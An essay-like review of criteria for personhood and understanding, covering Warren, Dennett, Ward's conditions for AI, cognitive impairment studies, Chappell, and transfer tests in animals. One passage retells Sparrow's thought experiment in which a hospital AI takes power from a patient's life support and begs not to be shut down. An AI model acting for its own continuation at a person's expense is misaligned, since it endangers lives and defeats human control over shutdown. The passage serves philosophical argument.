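A later version of the list has six: sentience, emotionality, reason, communication, self-awareness and moral agency.

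Warren thought that consciousness and reasoning alone might well be enough for personhood, and she didn't claim that a person must have all five traits. She took it as obvious only that a being with none of them is not a person. According to a summary from Oxford University Press, none of the six criteria is logically necessary, but the more of them a being meets, the more confidently we can call it a person.

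Strictly, then, Warren's account doesn't make understanding necessary, but it is hard to see how a being could do well by her criteria without it, because consciousness alone counts for little. For example, she thought that a newborn guppy can apparently feel pain, but that its right to life is too slight to outweigh a woman's right to an abortion.

Her definition of reasoning is very close to understanding in the sense of being able to handle new cases. It doesn't require creativity, because "new" describes the problem and not the solution. For example, a plumber can mend an unfamiliar boiler by a method she learned in training.

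The condition on communication involves another kind of novelty. Anyone who can talk about indefinitely many things will produce sentences that nobody has produced before, such as "My neighbour's dentist keeps three bicycles in her attic". Linguists such as Noam Chomsky call this ability creative. But people deserve little credit for producing such sentences, so if this is creativity, it is a minimal kind that nearly every speaker has.

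In another of Warren's thought experiments, alien scientists break the explorer's body into cells and, within seconds, grow hundreds of thousands of people from them, each with all his skills and knowledge. Warren regards every one of them as a genuine person, "though hardly unique". They have his knowledge without having worked any of it out themselves. Deutsch could accept them as people too, but only because they could go on to create explanations of their own.

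### Dennett's order of dependence

Dennett offers six familiar conditions of being a person in his moral sense: rationality, having mental states, being the object of a certain attitude or "stance", reciprocity, verbal communication, and a special kind of consciousness. He tried to show that these conditions build on one another.

Dennett begins with rationality, mental states and stance, which he treats as interdependent. We take what he calls the intentional stance towards something when we predict its behaviour by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts rationally on them. Anything whose behaviour we can predict or explain in this way is an intentional system. A good chess computer qualifies, because the best way to play against it is to ask what it is trying to do. A potted ivy that grows round a corner as though seeking the light also qualifies, though only barely. Dennett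 thinks there is no further question of whether the ivy "really" has beliefs. These conditions are therefore so easy to meet that a plant can meet them without understanding anything in the ordinary sense.

The next condition is reciprocity, which means that a person must be able to take the same stance towards others. A first-order intentional system has beliefs and desires, but none about beliefs or desires. A second-order intentional system also has beliefs or desires about beliefs and desires, whether its own or someone else's. A dog's desire for the biscuits in the cupboard is first-order, while a desire for its owner to believe that the cupboard is empty would be second-order.

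Dennett had once supposed that beliefs about beliefs depend on language. He came to think that the dependence runs the other way, and he used the work of Paul Grice, a British philosopher of language, to explain why. On Grice's original analysis, a speaker who means something by an utterance intends three things:

1. that the audience respond in a certain way;
2. that the audience recognise this intention;
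3. that the audience respond because they recognise it.

Intending an audience to recognise one's intention is a third-order intention. For contrast, Dennett imagines leaving out some china his daughter has broken, so that his wife will see it. He wants his wife to believe something, which is a second-order desire. But the plan works just as well if she never realises that he left the pieces there, so he hasn't told her anything. Speech requires the third-order intention, so a creature that could not form intentions about other minds could not mean anything by what it said.

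The last condition is self-consciousness. Dennett follows the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who held that people are responsible for an intentional action only if they were aware of it under the relevant description. A man who takes your umbrella by mistake knows that he is taking an umbrella, but not that it is yours. Only someone who knows what they are doing can give their reasons for it, and only someone who gives and hears reasons can be argued out of it. Dennett thinks that Frankfurt's second-order volitions depend on the same practice applied to oneself, as when someone reasons with, threatens or bribes herself in order to want something different. He doesn't count dogs at stud that stimulate themselves, apparently to increase their desire to mate, because the effect is purely physiological and the dogs aren't appealing to their own rationality.

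Dennett's example of a bird suggests that reciprocity doesn't require understanding, even though a belief about someone's belief sounds like understanding. Some birds that nest near the ground pretend to have a broken wing to lure predators away from the nest. We explain this by saying that the bird wants the predator to believe something false, and for Dennett this makes the bird as much a second-order system as any human. Yet the behaviour is inherited and rigid, and the bird need not have any such thought. Human speakers aren't normally aware of the complicated intentions Grice describes either. Dennett insists on conscious reasoning only for the dialogue with oneself, so this step in his account most clearly requires a grasp of reasons.

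Dennett's reliance on prediction causes a problem. Wilson (1984), in *Functionalism and Moral Personhood*, pointed out that a psychologist with a complete mechanical theory of human behaviour would no longer need to attribute beliefs to anyone. On Dennett's account, that psychologist would then have no reason to treat anyone as a person. This can't be right, because whether a woman understands her own reasons doesn't depend on how good her psychologist's theory is. Anyone who wants to use Dennett's conditions as tests of understanding has to treat them as claims about the being itself, which Dennett was unwilling to do.

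In *On Dennett's Conditions of Personhood*, Young argued against the requirement of reciprocity by imagining Grundy, a creature who is intelligent and has feelings but has no beliefs about anyone's beliefs. Grundy mistakes humans for hostile machines and sets out to destroy them. Young thinks we would hold him accountable for his crimes. This is doubtful, because Grundy couldn't have known he was killing anyone, and a human defendant with the same delusion would have a strong insanity defence. The example is a stronger objection if the question is moral standing rather than accountability. Grundy thinks and feels, and presumably doesn't want to die, so it isn't obvious that killing him would be less wrong than killing someone who understands other minds.

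### The dog that wanted the chair

Dennett's discussion of animals includes a story that bears directly on creativity. Peter Ashley wrote to him that one evening he was sitting in the only chair in which he let his dog sleep. The dog lay in front of him and whimpered, without success. She then went to the front door, where he could still see her, and scratched at it. Ashley got up to let her out. As soon as he reached the door, she ran back and climbed into the chair.

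The dog seems to have intended Ashley to believe that she wanted to go out, which would be a third-order intention. It matters that this belief was false, because if the dog had really wanted to go out, we could explain her scratching without supposing that she had any view of what was in his mind.

But Dennett then found a simpler explanation. Under Lloyd Morgan's canon, psychologists credit an animal with no more of a mind than its behaviour requires. The dog had probably scratched at the door many times before, and Ashley had come each time. The dog needed to believe only that scratching brings him to the door, just as someone who puts a coin in a vending machine expects a chocolate bar without supposing that the machine has beliefs.

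The simpler explanation would have been much less plausible if the dog had done something new. Dennett imagines her running to the window, looking out and growling suspiciously. If she had never got Ashley out of his chair that way before, she could not have been relying on a habit of his, and we would have to grant that she had some idea of what he would think. Dennett considers such skill highly implausible in a dog.

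The novelty of the trick would be evidence that the dog had a belief about Ashley's mind, but she could have that belief without doing anything new. Similarly, examiners set unseen questions because pupils could answer familiar ones from memory, not because they are testing for originality. Suppose that Ashley's dog knew that scratching misled him, and used the trick every evening for years. She would understand his mind as well on the thousandth evening as on the first, though we would find it harder to tell that she did.

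Novelty isn't conclusive evidence either. A dog might growl at the window because she heard a fox, then take the chair because it was free. A bird that feigns a broken wing can fool a fox that has never seen the trick, so it can't be relying on a habit it taught the fox, but it inherited the trick rather than inventing it. A convincing case would need behaviour that is new to both the individual and its species, and that suits what the victim is likely to believe.

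Warren treats creative work in much the same way. Her space traveller would be right to take art, religion and tool-making as good evidence that the aliens are people. But it would be "overly anthropocentric" to take the absence of these things as adequate evidence that they are not, since the aliens might be people who had moved beyond them or never developed them.

Creativity seems important to personhood, even though most accounts leave it out, because we rarely see someone's understanding directly, and an apt new remark or invention is one of the best signs of it. Anyone who thinks creativity is itself a condition of personhood has to show that it matters apart from being evidence of understanding. Deutsch tries to do this by arguing that all explanatory knowledge begins as somebody's guess, but the other accounts offer no such argument.

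### Ward's three conditions for AI

Ward, an AI researcher, draws on Locke, Frankfurt and Dennett to propose that an AI system must have agency, theory of mind and self-awareness to be a person.

A system has agency to the extent that it adapts its behaviour robustly, in a range of general environments, to achieve coherent goals. This standard is much stricter than the one Dennett's ivy meets. Ward notes that adapting so widely would suggest that the system has a rich causal model of the world, which is close to understanding how things depend on one another.

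Theory of mind is the capacity to attribute mental states to others. Ward adds that an AI person should be able to use it to communicate with others in language.

Self-awareness has four parts. A system should know facts about itself, know that those facts apply to it, learn about itself by introspection, and be able to evaluate and change itself. Ward illustrates the difference between the first two with an example from the philosopher John Perry, who sees that someone in a shop is leaving a trail of sugar and then realises that he himself is making the mess.

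All three conditions therefore involve understanding of the world, of others or of oneself. Creativity might be involved only in a being's ability to change its own goals. But a system that changed its goals in response to a good argument would satisfy this requirement, even if someone else had thought of the argument.

Ward then reviewed the evidence on large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots. On psychologists' tests of theory of mind, such as tasks about false beliefs and irony, the best models sometimes outperformed people, but their results depended heavily on the wording of the prompts. On questions about themselves, such as when their training data ended, models did better than chance but much worse than the human baseline. There was also some evidence of introspection. Models could predict which questions they would answer correctly, and models trained to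 make risky decisions could describe this tendency even though the training examples contained no description of it. Ward knew of no study that had tested whether a model can evaluate its own goals and change them.

Ward presented the theory at a 2024 workshop under the same title, and argued in the abstract that "no current AI system could plausibly be considered a person". The 2025 paper instead calls the evidence "surprisingly inconclusive". This position doesn't imply that current systems are persons, but it fits the evidence better than a confident "no", because nobody has run the tests that could show that they clearly fail.

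The models in these studies, such as GPT-4, are now old, and newer ones may well do better on tests of false belief. Better scores would not show whether a model can reflect on its own goals, and asking it would provide little evidence. If a model writes that it wishes it were less eager to please, it may be repeating what many people have written, much as Ashley's dog may have been repeating a scratch that had always worked.

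## People who seem to lack the two capacities

The usual candidates for persons who lack understanding or creativity are newborns, adults with severe cognitive disabilities and people with advanced dementia. The argument from these cases goes as follows:

1. If understanding and creativity are necessary for personhood, nobody who lacks either of them is a person.
2. Some human beings lack at least one of them.
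3. Those human beings are persons.
4. So understanding and creativity are not both necessary.

The first premise only spells out what "necessary" means, so a defender of the claim has to reject premise 2 or premise 3.

The same human cases appear in an older argument on behalf of animals, the argument from marginal cases, which some historians trace to the third-century philosopher Porphyry. According to this argument, if a human infant has moral status, then an animal with a similar mind must have it too, unless someone can point to a relevant difference. The argument against requiring understanding and creativity for personhood does not depend on any claim about animals.

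A newborn will normally gain the capacities, someone with advanced dementia used to have them, and an adult with a profound disability from birth may lack them for life. Counting people as persons because they will gain the capacities therefore includes only the newborn, and counting them because they once had the capacities includes only the person with dementia.

Most of the dispute is about premise 3, but premise 2 also needs checking. Many people with severe cognitive disabilities plainly understand a good deal, and a man who no longer recognises his wife may still know that his tea is too hot to drink. Clinical studies help because they measure what particular patients have lost.

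### Amnesia and the Torrance tests

People whose hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, is damaged on both sides have great difficulty forming new memories of facts and events. *Hippocampal amnesia disrupts creative thinking* (Duff, Kurczek and colleagues, 2013) examines whether such damage also impairs creativity. A dissertation by Rubin, a member of the team, includes the manuscript they submitted, with scores and sample answers (*Cognitive neuroscience methodologies provide insight into medial temporal lobe contributions to perception*, 2013).

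The team tested five patients and ten healthy people of similar age, sex, handedness and education. Three of the patients had suffered a loss of oxygen to the brain, and the other two a viral brain infection. The patients' IQs ranged from 84 to 106. Everyone took the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, which have a verbal half and a drawing half. The verbal tasks include listing uses for cardboard boxes and guessing what would follow if clouds had strings attached to them. In the drawing tasks, people turn fragments such as a large oval into pictures. The instructions and materials stayed in view throughout, so nobody had to remember them. The test's publisher scored the booklets.

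On the verbal half, the patients averaged 57.0 and the healthy group averaged 101.7. On the drawing half, the averages were 74.6 and 101.8. By national norms, the patients' averages were at the 3rd percentile for the verbal half and the 13th for the drawing half. One healthy participant thought of 26 uses for the boxes, including a suit of armour, while the matched patient thought of two, recycling them and building a fort. Given the oval, one healthy participant drew a golf course with Tiger Woods and his caddy, and another drew a giant tick that carried passengers over a city. One patient turned the oval into a bug, and another made it an egg and drew a chicken above it.

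These results are far from showing that the patients had no creativity. A percentile ranks people against one another, so someone would come last even if everyone were very creative. A fort made of boxes is a good idea. The patient who drew the chicken scored highest of the five on both halves, so must be the one who reached the 42nd percentile for drawing, which is not far below average.

The tests also measure only the part of creativity that *Factor structure of intelligence and divergent thinking subtests* describes as divergent thinking, the capacity to produce a variety of ideas in response to a prompt. In a 50-year follow-up, four of the test's scores had correlations of 0.20 to 0.29 with later personal achievements, so each accounted for only about 4 to 8 per cent of the variation in achievement.

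It is also unclear why the patients did badly. Duff and colleagues think that the hippocampus helps to recombine existing ideas into new ones. Rubin, Watson and colleagues (2014) support a similar view in *The role of the hippocampus in flexible cognition and social behavior*, citing a taxi driver with hippocampal damage who still knew his city's landmarks but struggled with routes that used minor roads. But perhaps such patients can combine ideas well enough and just have too few to combine. They usually find it very hard to make up a coherent story, yet in *Narrative construction is intact in episodic amnesia*, four such patients told coherent stories when a picture book supplied the details. Thinking of uses for a box also draws on memories of boxes, even when the question is on the table in front of the patient.

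Amnesia is therefore a counterexample only to the stronger claim that a person must be about as inventive as most people. The patients are obviously persons, and that judgment does not depend on their test scores.

### Losing concepts

Semantic dementia comes closer to a loss of understanding. It is a rare degenerative disease in which people gradually forget what things are. *The meaning of ‘life’ and other abstract words* describes a reliable progression in which patients first confuse closely related things and later fail even with broad categories. A patient might at first mistake a zebra for a horse, and some years later be unable to tell that it is an animal.

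According to the review *Frontotemporal Dementias*, patients do badly on tasks that use pictures and sounds, as well as on those that use words, which suggests a breakdown in conceptual knowledge rather than in language. They often don't realise that they have stopped understanding things.

*The anterior temporal lobes are critically involved in acquiring new conceptual knowledge* reports on seven patients recruited from memory clinics in England. The tests included naming pictures, matching spoken words to pictures and deciding which pictures go together, such as a cactus and a camel. Except in the most severe cases, the patients spoke fluently and grammatically and were well oriented in time and space. The researchers concluded that their disease also interferes with learning new concepts, because patients have trouble combining a thing's features.

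A patient can fail such tests for reasons other than a missing concept. In one older task, patients saw a picture and drew it about ten seconds after the researcher took it away, so they might have done badly because they forgot the picture. In *Drawing from name in semantic dementia reveals graded object knowledge representations*, patients received only an object's name and drew the object from what they knew. Three of them drew over a longer period, and their drawings showed their knowledge gradually disappearing.

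Even so, someone can lose many concepts without losing understanding in general. *Semantic dementia Brazilian study of nineteen cases* found that patients had difficulty with words and non-verbal knowledge, but kept their visuospatial skills and memories of their own lives. A woman who can't say what a corkscrew is for may still grasp how some things depend on one another. She may find her way home, for example, and know that her sister is cross because she missed lunch.

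These patients are also difficult to use as counterexamples because a patient has to follow instructions to take a test, so anyone who can be tested still understands something. Doctors have to judge people who may understand nothing by their brain damage and lack of response, which can be misleading. A massive stroke left the French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby almost completely paralysed, but he learned to signal with an eyelid and dictated a memoir. Chappell (2011), in *On the very idea of criteria for personhood*, asks whether he could really have stopped being a person if he had not found a way to communicate.

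Premise 2 is therefore best supported for newborns, who create nothing. It is very likely also true of some people with profound disabilities or end-stage dementia, but test scores don't establish this.

### Where to set the standard

The number of people who fail depends on how much creativity or understanding the claim requires. The table gives rough guesses for a demanding and an undemanding version of each requirement.

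| What a person must be able to do | Humans who would probably fail | Non-humans that might pass |
|---|---|---|
| Have ideas that are new to the world | Most adults and nearly all children | Perhaps some AI systems |
| Have ideas that are new to oneself | Newborns and people in the last stages of dementia | A dog that invents a trick to get a chair; perhaps a chatbot |
| Explain why things happen | Newborns, toddlers and many people with severe cognitive disabilities | Perhaps some AI systems |
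| Adjust sensibly to a new situation | People with almost no awareness of their surroundings | Dogs, crows and rats; perhaps some AI systems |

A demanding definition of understanding or creativity excludes many humans whom almost everyone regards as persons, while a less demanding one includes animals and still excludes some humans. The philosopher Peter Singer thinks the same is true of any such characteristic, because whatever all humans have in common, some other animals also have.

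A defender of an undemanding definition might be happy to count the dog as a person. But then the dog's life would matter as much as its owner's, and few defenders want to accept that.

### Accepting the result, or appealing to the future

Some philosophers reject premise 3. Singer uses "person" to mean a rational and self-conscious being, a definition that excludes newborns. The bioethicist Tristram Engelhardt wrote that if a person is a responsible agent with rights and duties, "children are not persons in a strict sense" (quoted by Chappell).

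Singer's view still gives newborns some protection. A newborn can suffer, so it has moral status whether or not it is a person, and its parents' love gives everyone else another reason to protect it. Singer can add that our certainty about newborns may be a prejudice in favour of our own species, like the certainty many people once had that their own race mattered more. But his view implies that killing a healthy baby wrongs the baby less than killing an adult wrongs the adult. Most people are more confident that this is false than they are in any theory of personhood.

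Chappell also objects that philosophers such as Singer seem to adopt a criterion because it fits our intuitions about who matters, and then use it to overturn our intuitions about babies and disabled people. It isn't clear why the first intuitions deserve more trust. Singer could answer that any useful moral theory will correct some of the intuitions it started from. That is true, but the intuition that babies matter as much as adults is one of our strongest, so it's strange to give it up first.

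Another reply is that newborns count because of what lies ahead of them. The most plausible version is the philosopher Don Marquis's argument that killing is wrong because it deprives the victim of a valuable future. This avoids the usual objection that potential members of a group don't have the rights of actual members, because a newborn already has a future to lose. But an embryo has one too, and a woman with advanced dementia has little left of the kind of future Marquis means. We could add that anyone who has ever had the two capacities remains a person for life. The woman with dementia would then count, but an adult who has been profoundly disabled since birth still wouldn't.

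### Kinds, clusters and degrees

An appeal to kinds covers all three groups by counting a being as a person if it belongs to a kind whose members normally have the capacities. The philosopher Tibor Machan compares people who lack them to a broken chair, which is no good for sitting on but is still a chair. Chappell points out that we give a right of free speech to babies who can't speak, because human beings characteristically speak, whereas giving this right to a horse would be ridiculous.

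The appeal to kinds also explains why never learning to speak seems a misfortune for a human being but not for a cat. The philosopher Jeff McMahan thinks only an individual's own characteristics count, and for that reason he denies that a person with such a disability has suffered a grave misfortune.

Still, it is hard to see why your standing should depend on what other members of your species can do. The philosopher James Rachels imagined a chimpanzee that learned to read and write. He objected that it could not go to university if we had to treat it according to what is normal for chimpanzees. Chappell treats being human as sufficient for personhood but not necessary, so this chimpanzee could still be a person. It would qualify because of its own abilities, whereas a human without those abilities would qualify because other humans have them.

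The philosopher Peter Carruthers imagined discovering that human beings were two species that could not interbreed. It would plainly be wrong for the majority species to deny the minority species its rights. Chappell agrees, and replies that there can be more than one species of persons. But presumably both species would count as persons because their members typically think, talk and so on. Personhood might then still require understanding and creativity in the species generally, but not in every member.

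On a cluster view, an individual is a person if they have enough of the properties on a list such as Warren's, but no single property is necessary. A newborn who can't reason may still count because she feels pain, has emotions and communicates by crying. Many ordinary words seem to work this way. Chess and hide-and-seek are both games, though it is hard to name anything that all games share. But anyone who adopts a cluster view must give up the claim that understanding and creativity are necessary. The view also doesn't help with the hardest cases, because a profoundly disabled adult may have no more of the listed properties than a dog has.

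Personhood might instead come in degrees, as understanding and creativity do. We would then not have to name the day on which a child becomes a person. But some adults would also be persons to a greater degree than others. The five patients with amnesia would be slightly lesser persons than the healthy people matched with them, and a brilliant surgeon would be more of a person than the porter who wheels in her patients. The political philosopher John Rawls suggested a way to avoid this ranking. All points inside a circle are equally inside it, however near the edge, and everyone above some minimum could likewise count equally. But somebody would have to choose the minimum, and would again face the choice between a demanding and an undemanding definition.

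### Being some mother's child

Eva Feder Kittay, an American philosopher whose daughter has severe cognitive disabilities, rejects the idea that a person must have capacities such as rationality. She argues that personhood depends on having a place in relationships with other people, especially relationships of care. In her view, everyone is some mother's child, so whoever treats a disabled woman as less than a person also wrongs those who raised her.

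Kittay's account fits how parents see a disabled child, whom they don't love any less for lacking some abilities. But a baby whom nobody loves is as much a person as any other, so standing can't depend on whether anyone cares. Kittay can reply that an abandoned baby is still some mother's child, but so is a puppy. To exclude the puppy, she has to say that the mother must be a human being, which relies on kinds again, or a person, which relies on a definition she has yet to give.

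### Treating a child as a person first

Chappell draws on both the kind a being belongs to and its relationships to argue against the criterial view, the view that having certain listed properties makes a being a person. Chappell agrees that rationality and self-awareness are part of our idea of a person, but regards them as parts of an ideal rather than requirements for personhood.

Parents treat a newborn as a person from the start, without waiting for it to pass any tests. A mother asks her three-day-old baby whether he would like more milk, knowing that he can't answer. When a toddler dumps a book in his sister's lap, his mother tells him how kind he is to share it. He may have had no idea what he was doing, and Chappell thinks there may have been no fact about what he was doing until his mother spoke. He learns from her reaction to see what he did as giving.

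Children learn words in much the same way. Babies babble all sorts of sounds, and their parents respond to the ones that resemble words. By treating their daughter as though she had said "tiger", they help her learn the word. Chappell calls such treatment "proleptic", meaning that it assumes something is true before it is.

If Chappell is right, children come to understand partly because other people treat them as if they already do. It would then be perverse to withhold this treatment until they pass a test of understanding. By contrast, a baby can feel pain however people treat him. Chappell accepts this and concludes that sentience is not one of the properties that make a being a person.

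Defenders of the criterial view can accept nearly everything Chappell says about parents. They can say that we should treat babies as persons because this is how babies become persons. Stephen Darwall, a moral philosopher whom Chappell quotes, similarly holds that adults sometimes treat children as responsible in order to make them so, while realising that for now this is an illusion. Chappell replies that it is an illusion only if the child must already have the capacities, which is the point in dispute.

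Treating a creature as a person also doesn't always make it one. Chappell notes that devoted owners speak to cats and even stick insects as though to people, and the animals never become persons. So a baby must already have something that enables him to respond to this treatment, and it looks very much like an early capacity for understanding.

Some children never respond, like Matty, the severely disabled boy in Nick Hornby's novel *A Long Way Down*, which Chappell quotes. His mother, Maureen, decorates a bedroom for him. She chooses curtains with trains on them, though he doesn't know what a train is, and buys comics to find out what a boy of his age might be thinking about. Chappell concedes that there is something delusional in this, but sees it as an exaggerated form of the charity that all of us need from one another. Maureen may well be right to treat Matty this way. But her behaviour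 is touching rather than absurd because he is a human boy, and we would worry about her if she treated a household object the same way.

### A being nobody has recognised

Chappell allows for non-human persons and describes three ways we might come to recognise some. We might meet a new species, such as aliens or angels, whose members are characteristically persons. A species we already know might change as a whole. Or a single individual might behave like a person although others of its kind don't, as with Locke's talking parrot or, in principle, a possessed fridge.

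Chappell grants that in such cases we might have to use something like a list of criteria, though probably not one as tidy as Warren's. The answer might not be a plain yes or no, and our judgement would depend on reactions we could not fully put into words. But Chappell argues that, because "we have met humans before", a procedure for strangers tells us nothing about babies.

This creates a problem for any being that nobody has yet recognised as a person. If we can see a being's understanding properly only once we treat it as a person, we may overlook understanding in beings we don't treat that way. Our treatment may even prevent them from developing it.

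Chappell's example of failed recognition is Australia, where British and Irish settlers behaved as though the land had no inhabitants. Aboriginal Australians were persons whatever the settlers thought, and Chappell can say so because they were human, but that reason doesn't apply to an unknown species. If its members were persons before we noticed, then something about them made them persons, and the obvious candidates are properties like those on Warren's list. If our recognition made them persons, then nothing we did to them beforehand wronged a person. The first option is much more believable, but it brings Chappell's view of non-humans close to the view it was meant to replace.

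The argument about children also suggests that, before deciding an unfamiliar being understands nothing, people should spend time treating it as though it might. They may see understanding that isn't there, as fond pet owners do, but if they never try, they may miss signs of real understanding.

### Sparrow's hospital

In *The Turing Triage Test*, Sparrow proposes a way to tell when a machine would have the moral standing of a person. He adapts it from Alan Turing's suggestion that a machine counts as intelligent if people can't distinguish it from a human in a typed conversation. Triage means deciding which patients to treat when there isn't enough help for all of them.

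Sparrow would judge whether machines have become persons by comparing two decisions in a hospital that has lost most of its power. In the first, two patients are on life support, and the senior medical officer can keep only one of them alive. The choice may haunt the officer for years. Later, the battery fails on the hospital's diagnostic computer, an AI system that learns, reasons and talks so well that callers take it for a human being. It begins to draw power from the surviving patient's life support. Switching it off would fuse its circuits and permanently disable it, and it begs the officer not to. No other lives depend on this second decision. In Sparrow's view, machines will have become persons when the second decision is a moral dilemma of roughly the same difficulty as the first.

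Sparrow argues that if personhood consists in having certain mental capacities, future machines will probably qualify as persons. Engineers could improve a machine's memory, reasoning and long-term plans until they far exceeded any human's, and we would then always have to save the machine over a human. Sparrow finds this so hard to believe that he takes it as a reason to reject the capacity view.

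The argument works less well against a view like Rawls's, on which everyone above a minimum counts equally. On that view, a machine with ten times the patient's intelligence would have only an equal claim to the electricity. Sparrow would still have to be persuaded that a machine could have an equal claim, but that is easier to believe than that it could have a greater one.

In Sparrow's own account, which draws on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, a person is a being toward whom responses such as grief, sympathy and remorse are appropriate. Remorse is a response to a particular individual, and someone who feels it may see the victim's face in dreams. Sparrow thinks we can't seriously feel remorse toward a machine, because we can't seriously believe that it has an inner life.

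To explain why, he imagines a machine that looks like a filing cabinet covered in flashing lights. Its engineer tells us which patterns mean pain and which mean happiness. Later she realizes she read the wrong manual and gives us a different list. After that, we have no way of knowing whether she is right this time, or whether the machine feels anything at all. Sparrow says that we never have this general doubt about people, because we simply see that someone who has burned their hand is in pain. Giving the machine a realistic face wouldn't help, because the doubt would return once we learned that somebody had built the machine. He concludes that only creatures of "flesh and blood" with expressive bodies and faces can pass, though he leaves open the case of artificial beings made of living tissue.

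Bauby's case is a problem for this account. Before he found a way to signal, a visitor could have learned very little from his face about what he was thinking, yet a doctor who let him die to save a computer would still have had every reason for remorse. Sparrow could answer that Bauby was a human being, and human beings normally have expressive faces. But he would then be relying on what is normal for Bauby's kind rather than on Bauby's own face.

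A being may be a person even if we feel no remorse about destroying it. Many slave owners felt no remorse about what they did. Sparrow claims that remorse over a machine would be inappropriate whatever people feel, but that depends on whether the machine has an inner life. The story of the wrong manual shows only that we might not be able to tell whether it does.

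## What understanding is, and how it is tested in animals

Judging whether a gorilla, a crow or a patient who cannot speak understands something requires a view of what understanding is and what behaviour would reveal it. Philosophers have mostly studied what understanding is with adult humans in mind, while psychologists have spent decades on tests for animals that can't report their thoughts. The two lines of work fit together fairly well, because most recent accounts describe understanding partly by what it lets a thinker do in unfamiliar cases.

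### Grasping how things depend on one another

Suppose a friend tells you that the moon's gravity causes the tides. You now know the cause, but from that alone you couldn't explain why most coasts have two high tides a day instead of one. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard uses this example, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), to argue that knowing a cause isn't enough to understand why something happens. You also need some grasp of how the cause produces the effect.

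Jonathan Kvanvig describes understanding as a grasp of the "explanatory and conceptual connections" between pieces of information. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, find broad agreement on this idea among philosophers who study knowledge. These philosophers disagree about where the connections are. Kvanvig places them among the contents of a person's beliefs, while Stephen Grimm places them in the world, as when rust depends on moisture. Grimm's version is easier to apply to animals, because an experimenter can change what depends on what and watch how the animal responds.

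Grimm compares what a person grasps to a map of variables joined by arrows. In a map of a tumble dryer, arrows run from the plug and the door switch to the current, and from the current to the drum and the heater. Someone who grasps this map can work out that opening the door will stop the drum, and that turning the drum by hand won't switch on the heater. Grimm calls such maps "mobile" because a mind that has taken one in properly can answer "what if" questions by following how a change in one part affects the rest.

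Alison Hills calls the ability to do this "cognitive control". In her moral example, you might accept on someone's word that giving to charity is right because we owe help to the very needy, but have only a vague idea of how that reason supports the conclusion. To understand why giving is right, you would need to be able to draw further conclusions from the connection, such as what you would owe if the needy were no longer poor. The philosopher of science Henk de Regt also emphasises new cases. A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of one she has never seen before.

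Some philosophers think these abilities don't distinguish understanding from knowledge. Emily Sullivan points out that even simple knowledge requires an ability, since to know that a traffic light is red, you must be someone who would have noticed if it had been green. Grimm (2006) argues in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?* that understanding is a kind of knowledge. Experimenters don't need to settle whether it is, because an animal that copes with changed conditions has more than an isolated fact either way.

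Understanding also differs from skill. Research by the psychologist Frank Keil found that many people who ride bicycles well are badly wrong about how the pedals drive the bicycle. They can ride in the usual conditions but can't predict what would happen if someone rearranged the chain. The mountain gorillas that Byrne watched preparing nettles were skilled. To test whether they understood what folding the leaves was for, researchers could give them nettles that don't sting and see whether they still folded the leaves.

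The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* separates understanding why something is so from understanding a whole subject, such as politics. Animal experiments nearly always concern the first kind. A crow could understand why the water in a tube rose without understanding anything else about liquids.

### Whether understanding requires words or awareness

Linda Zagzebski thinks that people who understand something can normally give their reasons. Workers who sort newly hatched chicks may know a chick's sex without being able to say how, but it sounds odd to say that someone understands the American Civil War and can't explain any of it. If she is right about all understanding, animals without language don't understand anything.

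Her example fits wars much better than simple mechanisms. A woman who loses her speech to a stroke can still be able to make tea in a stranger's kitchen, where the kettle and tap work differently from her own. She seems to understand kettles as well as she did before. Grimm accepts that someone can understand a thing without being able to put it into words. Other philosophers suggest that a creature might grasp causes directly by handling things and noticing what changes, and only later form a mental map of them.

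The other accounts are less definite about animals. Hills includes explaining something in your own words among the abilities involved in understanding. That takes language, but an animal might still manage some of the inferences. De Regt writes about scientists who use theories, though applying knowledge to a new case doesn't in itself require language. Kvanvig's account requires beliefs that fit together, so it would cover an animal only if the animal has beliefs.

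None of the four accounts clearly requires conscious experience. De Regt argues that the "aha!" feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding, and conspiracy theorists can feel it strongly while understanding nothing. His argument doesn't prove that a being with no experiences could understand, since the scientists he discusses are all conscious. Zagzebski's view is more demanding here too, because she thinks people who understand can tell that they do.

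The experiments below test for understanding in Grimm's sense. A reader who agrees with Zagzebski can accept every result and still say that the animals understand nothing, but will have to say the same about the woman in the kitchen.

### How a transfer test works

An animal can succeed at a task because it understands the task or because it has learned a shortcut that happens to work. Transfer tests separate the two in three steps:

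1. Find the simplest rule that would have produced all the animal's successes so far.
2. Build a new case in which an animal following that rule would behave differently from one that understands.
3. Compare what the animal does with what each explanation predicts.

Suppose a monkey has learned to choose between two strings. One has a grape on the end and the other has a cut in it, so pulling it brings nothing. In training, the whole string was always red. The monkey might understand that a cut string can't move a grape, or it might just pull red things. So the experimenter makes both strings white. A monkey that relied on colour now has to guess, and will be right about 50 per cent of the time. One that understands should nearly always choose the whole string, though lapses of attention might lower its score to 85 per cent.

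Suppose the monkey gets 8 out of 10. Each correct choice is 0.85 ÷ 0.5 = 1.7 times as likely if the monkey understands as it is if the monkey is guessing, and each mistake is 0.15 ÷ 0.5 = 0.3 times as likely. Multiplying these together for eight correct choices and two mistakes gives

1.7^8 × 0.3^2 ≈ 6.3

The result therefore favours understanding by about 6 to 1. The probability that the monkey understands also depends on how plausible the idea was beforehand. If we started with odds of 1 to 4 that the monkey understood, we should now put them at about 1.6 to 1, a probability of about 61 per cent. One correct choice more or less would have made a large difference. Nine out of ten would have favoured understanding by about 36 to 1, while seven out of ten would have been almost no evidence either way.

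The calculation compares only these two explanations. A monkey might instead have learned to avoid any string with a gap, without understanding why gaps matter. This rule also predicts 85 per cent, so the result can't count against it, and the experimenter has to return to the first step. In the next case, a knot of thin thread might join the two sides of the gap, so that the cut string works again.

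An animal that gets a grape for each correct choice may also learn a new rule during the test, so the first few trials are the most informative. Failure is hard to interpret too, because a monkey that pulls a cut string may understand strings but not have noticed the cut.

### Tubes with traps

Povinelli and Henley (2020) credit the primatologist Elisabetta Visalberghi with reviving interest in what tool use can reveal about animals' understanding of causes. In her best-known task, food lies inside a clear horizontal tube with a small well in the middle of its floor, called the trap. The animal has to push the food out with a stick, and if it pushes from the wrong end, the food drops into the trap.

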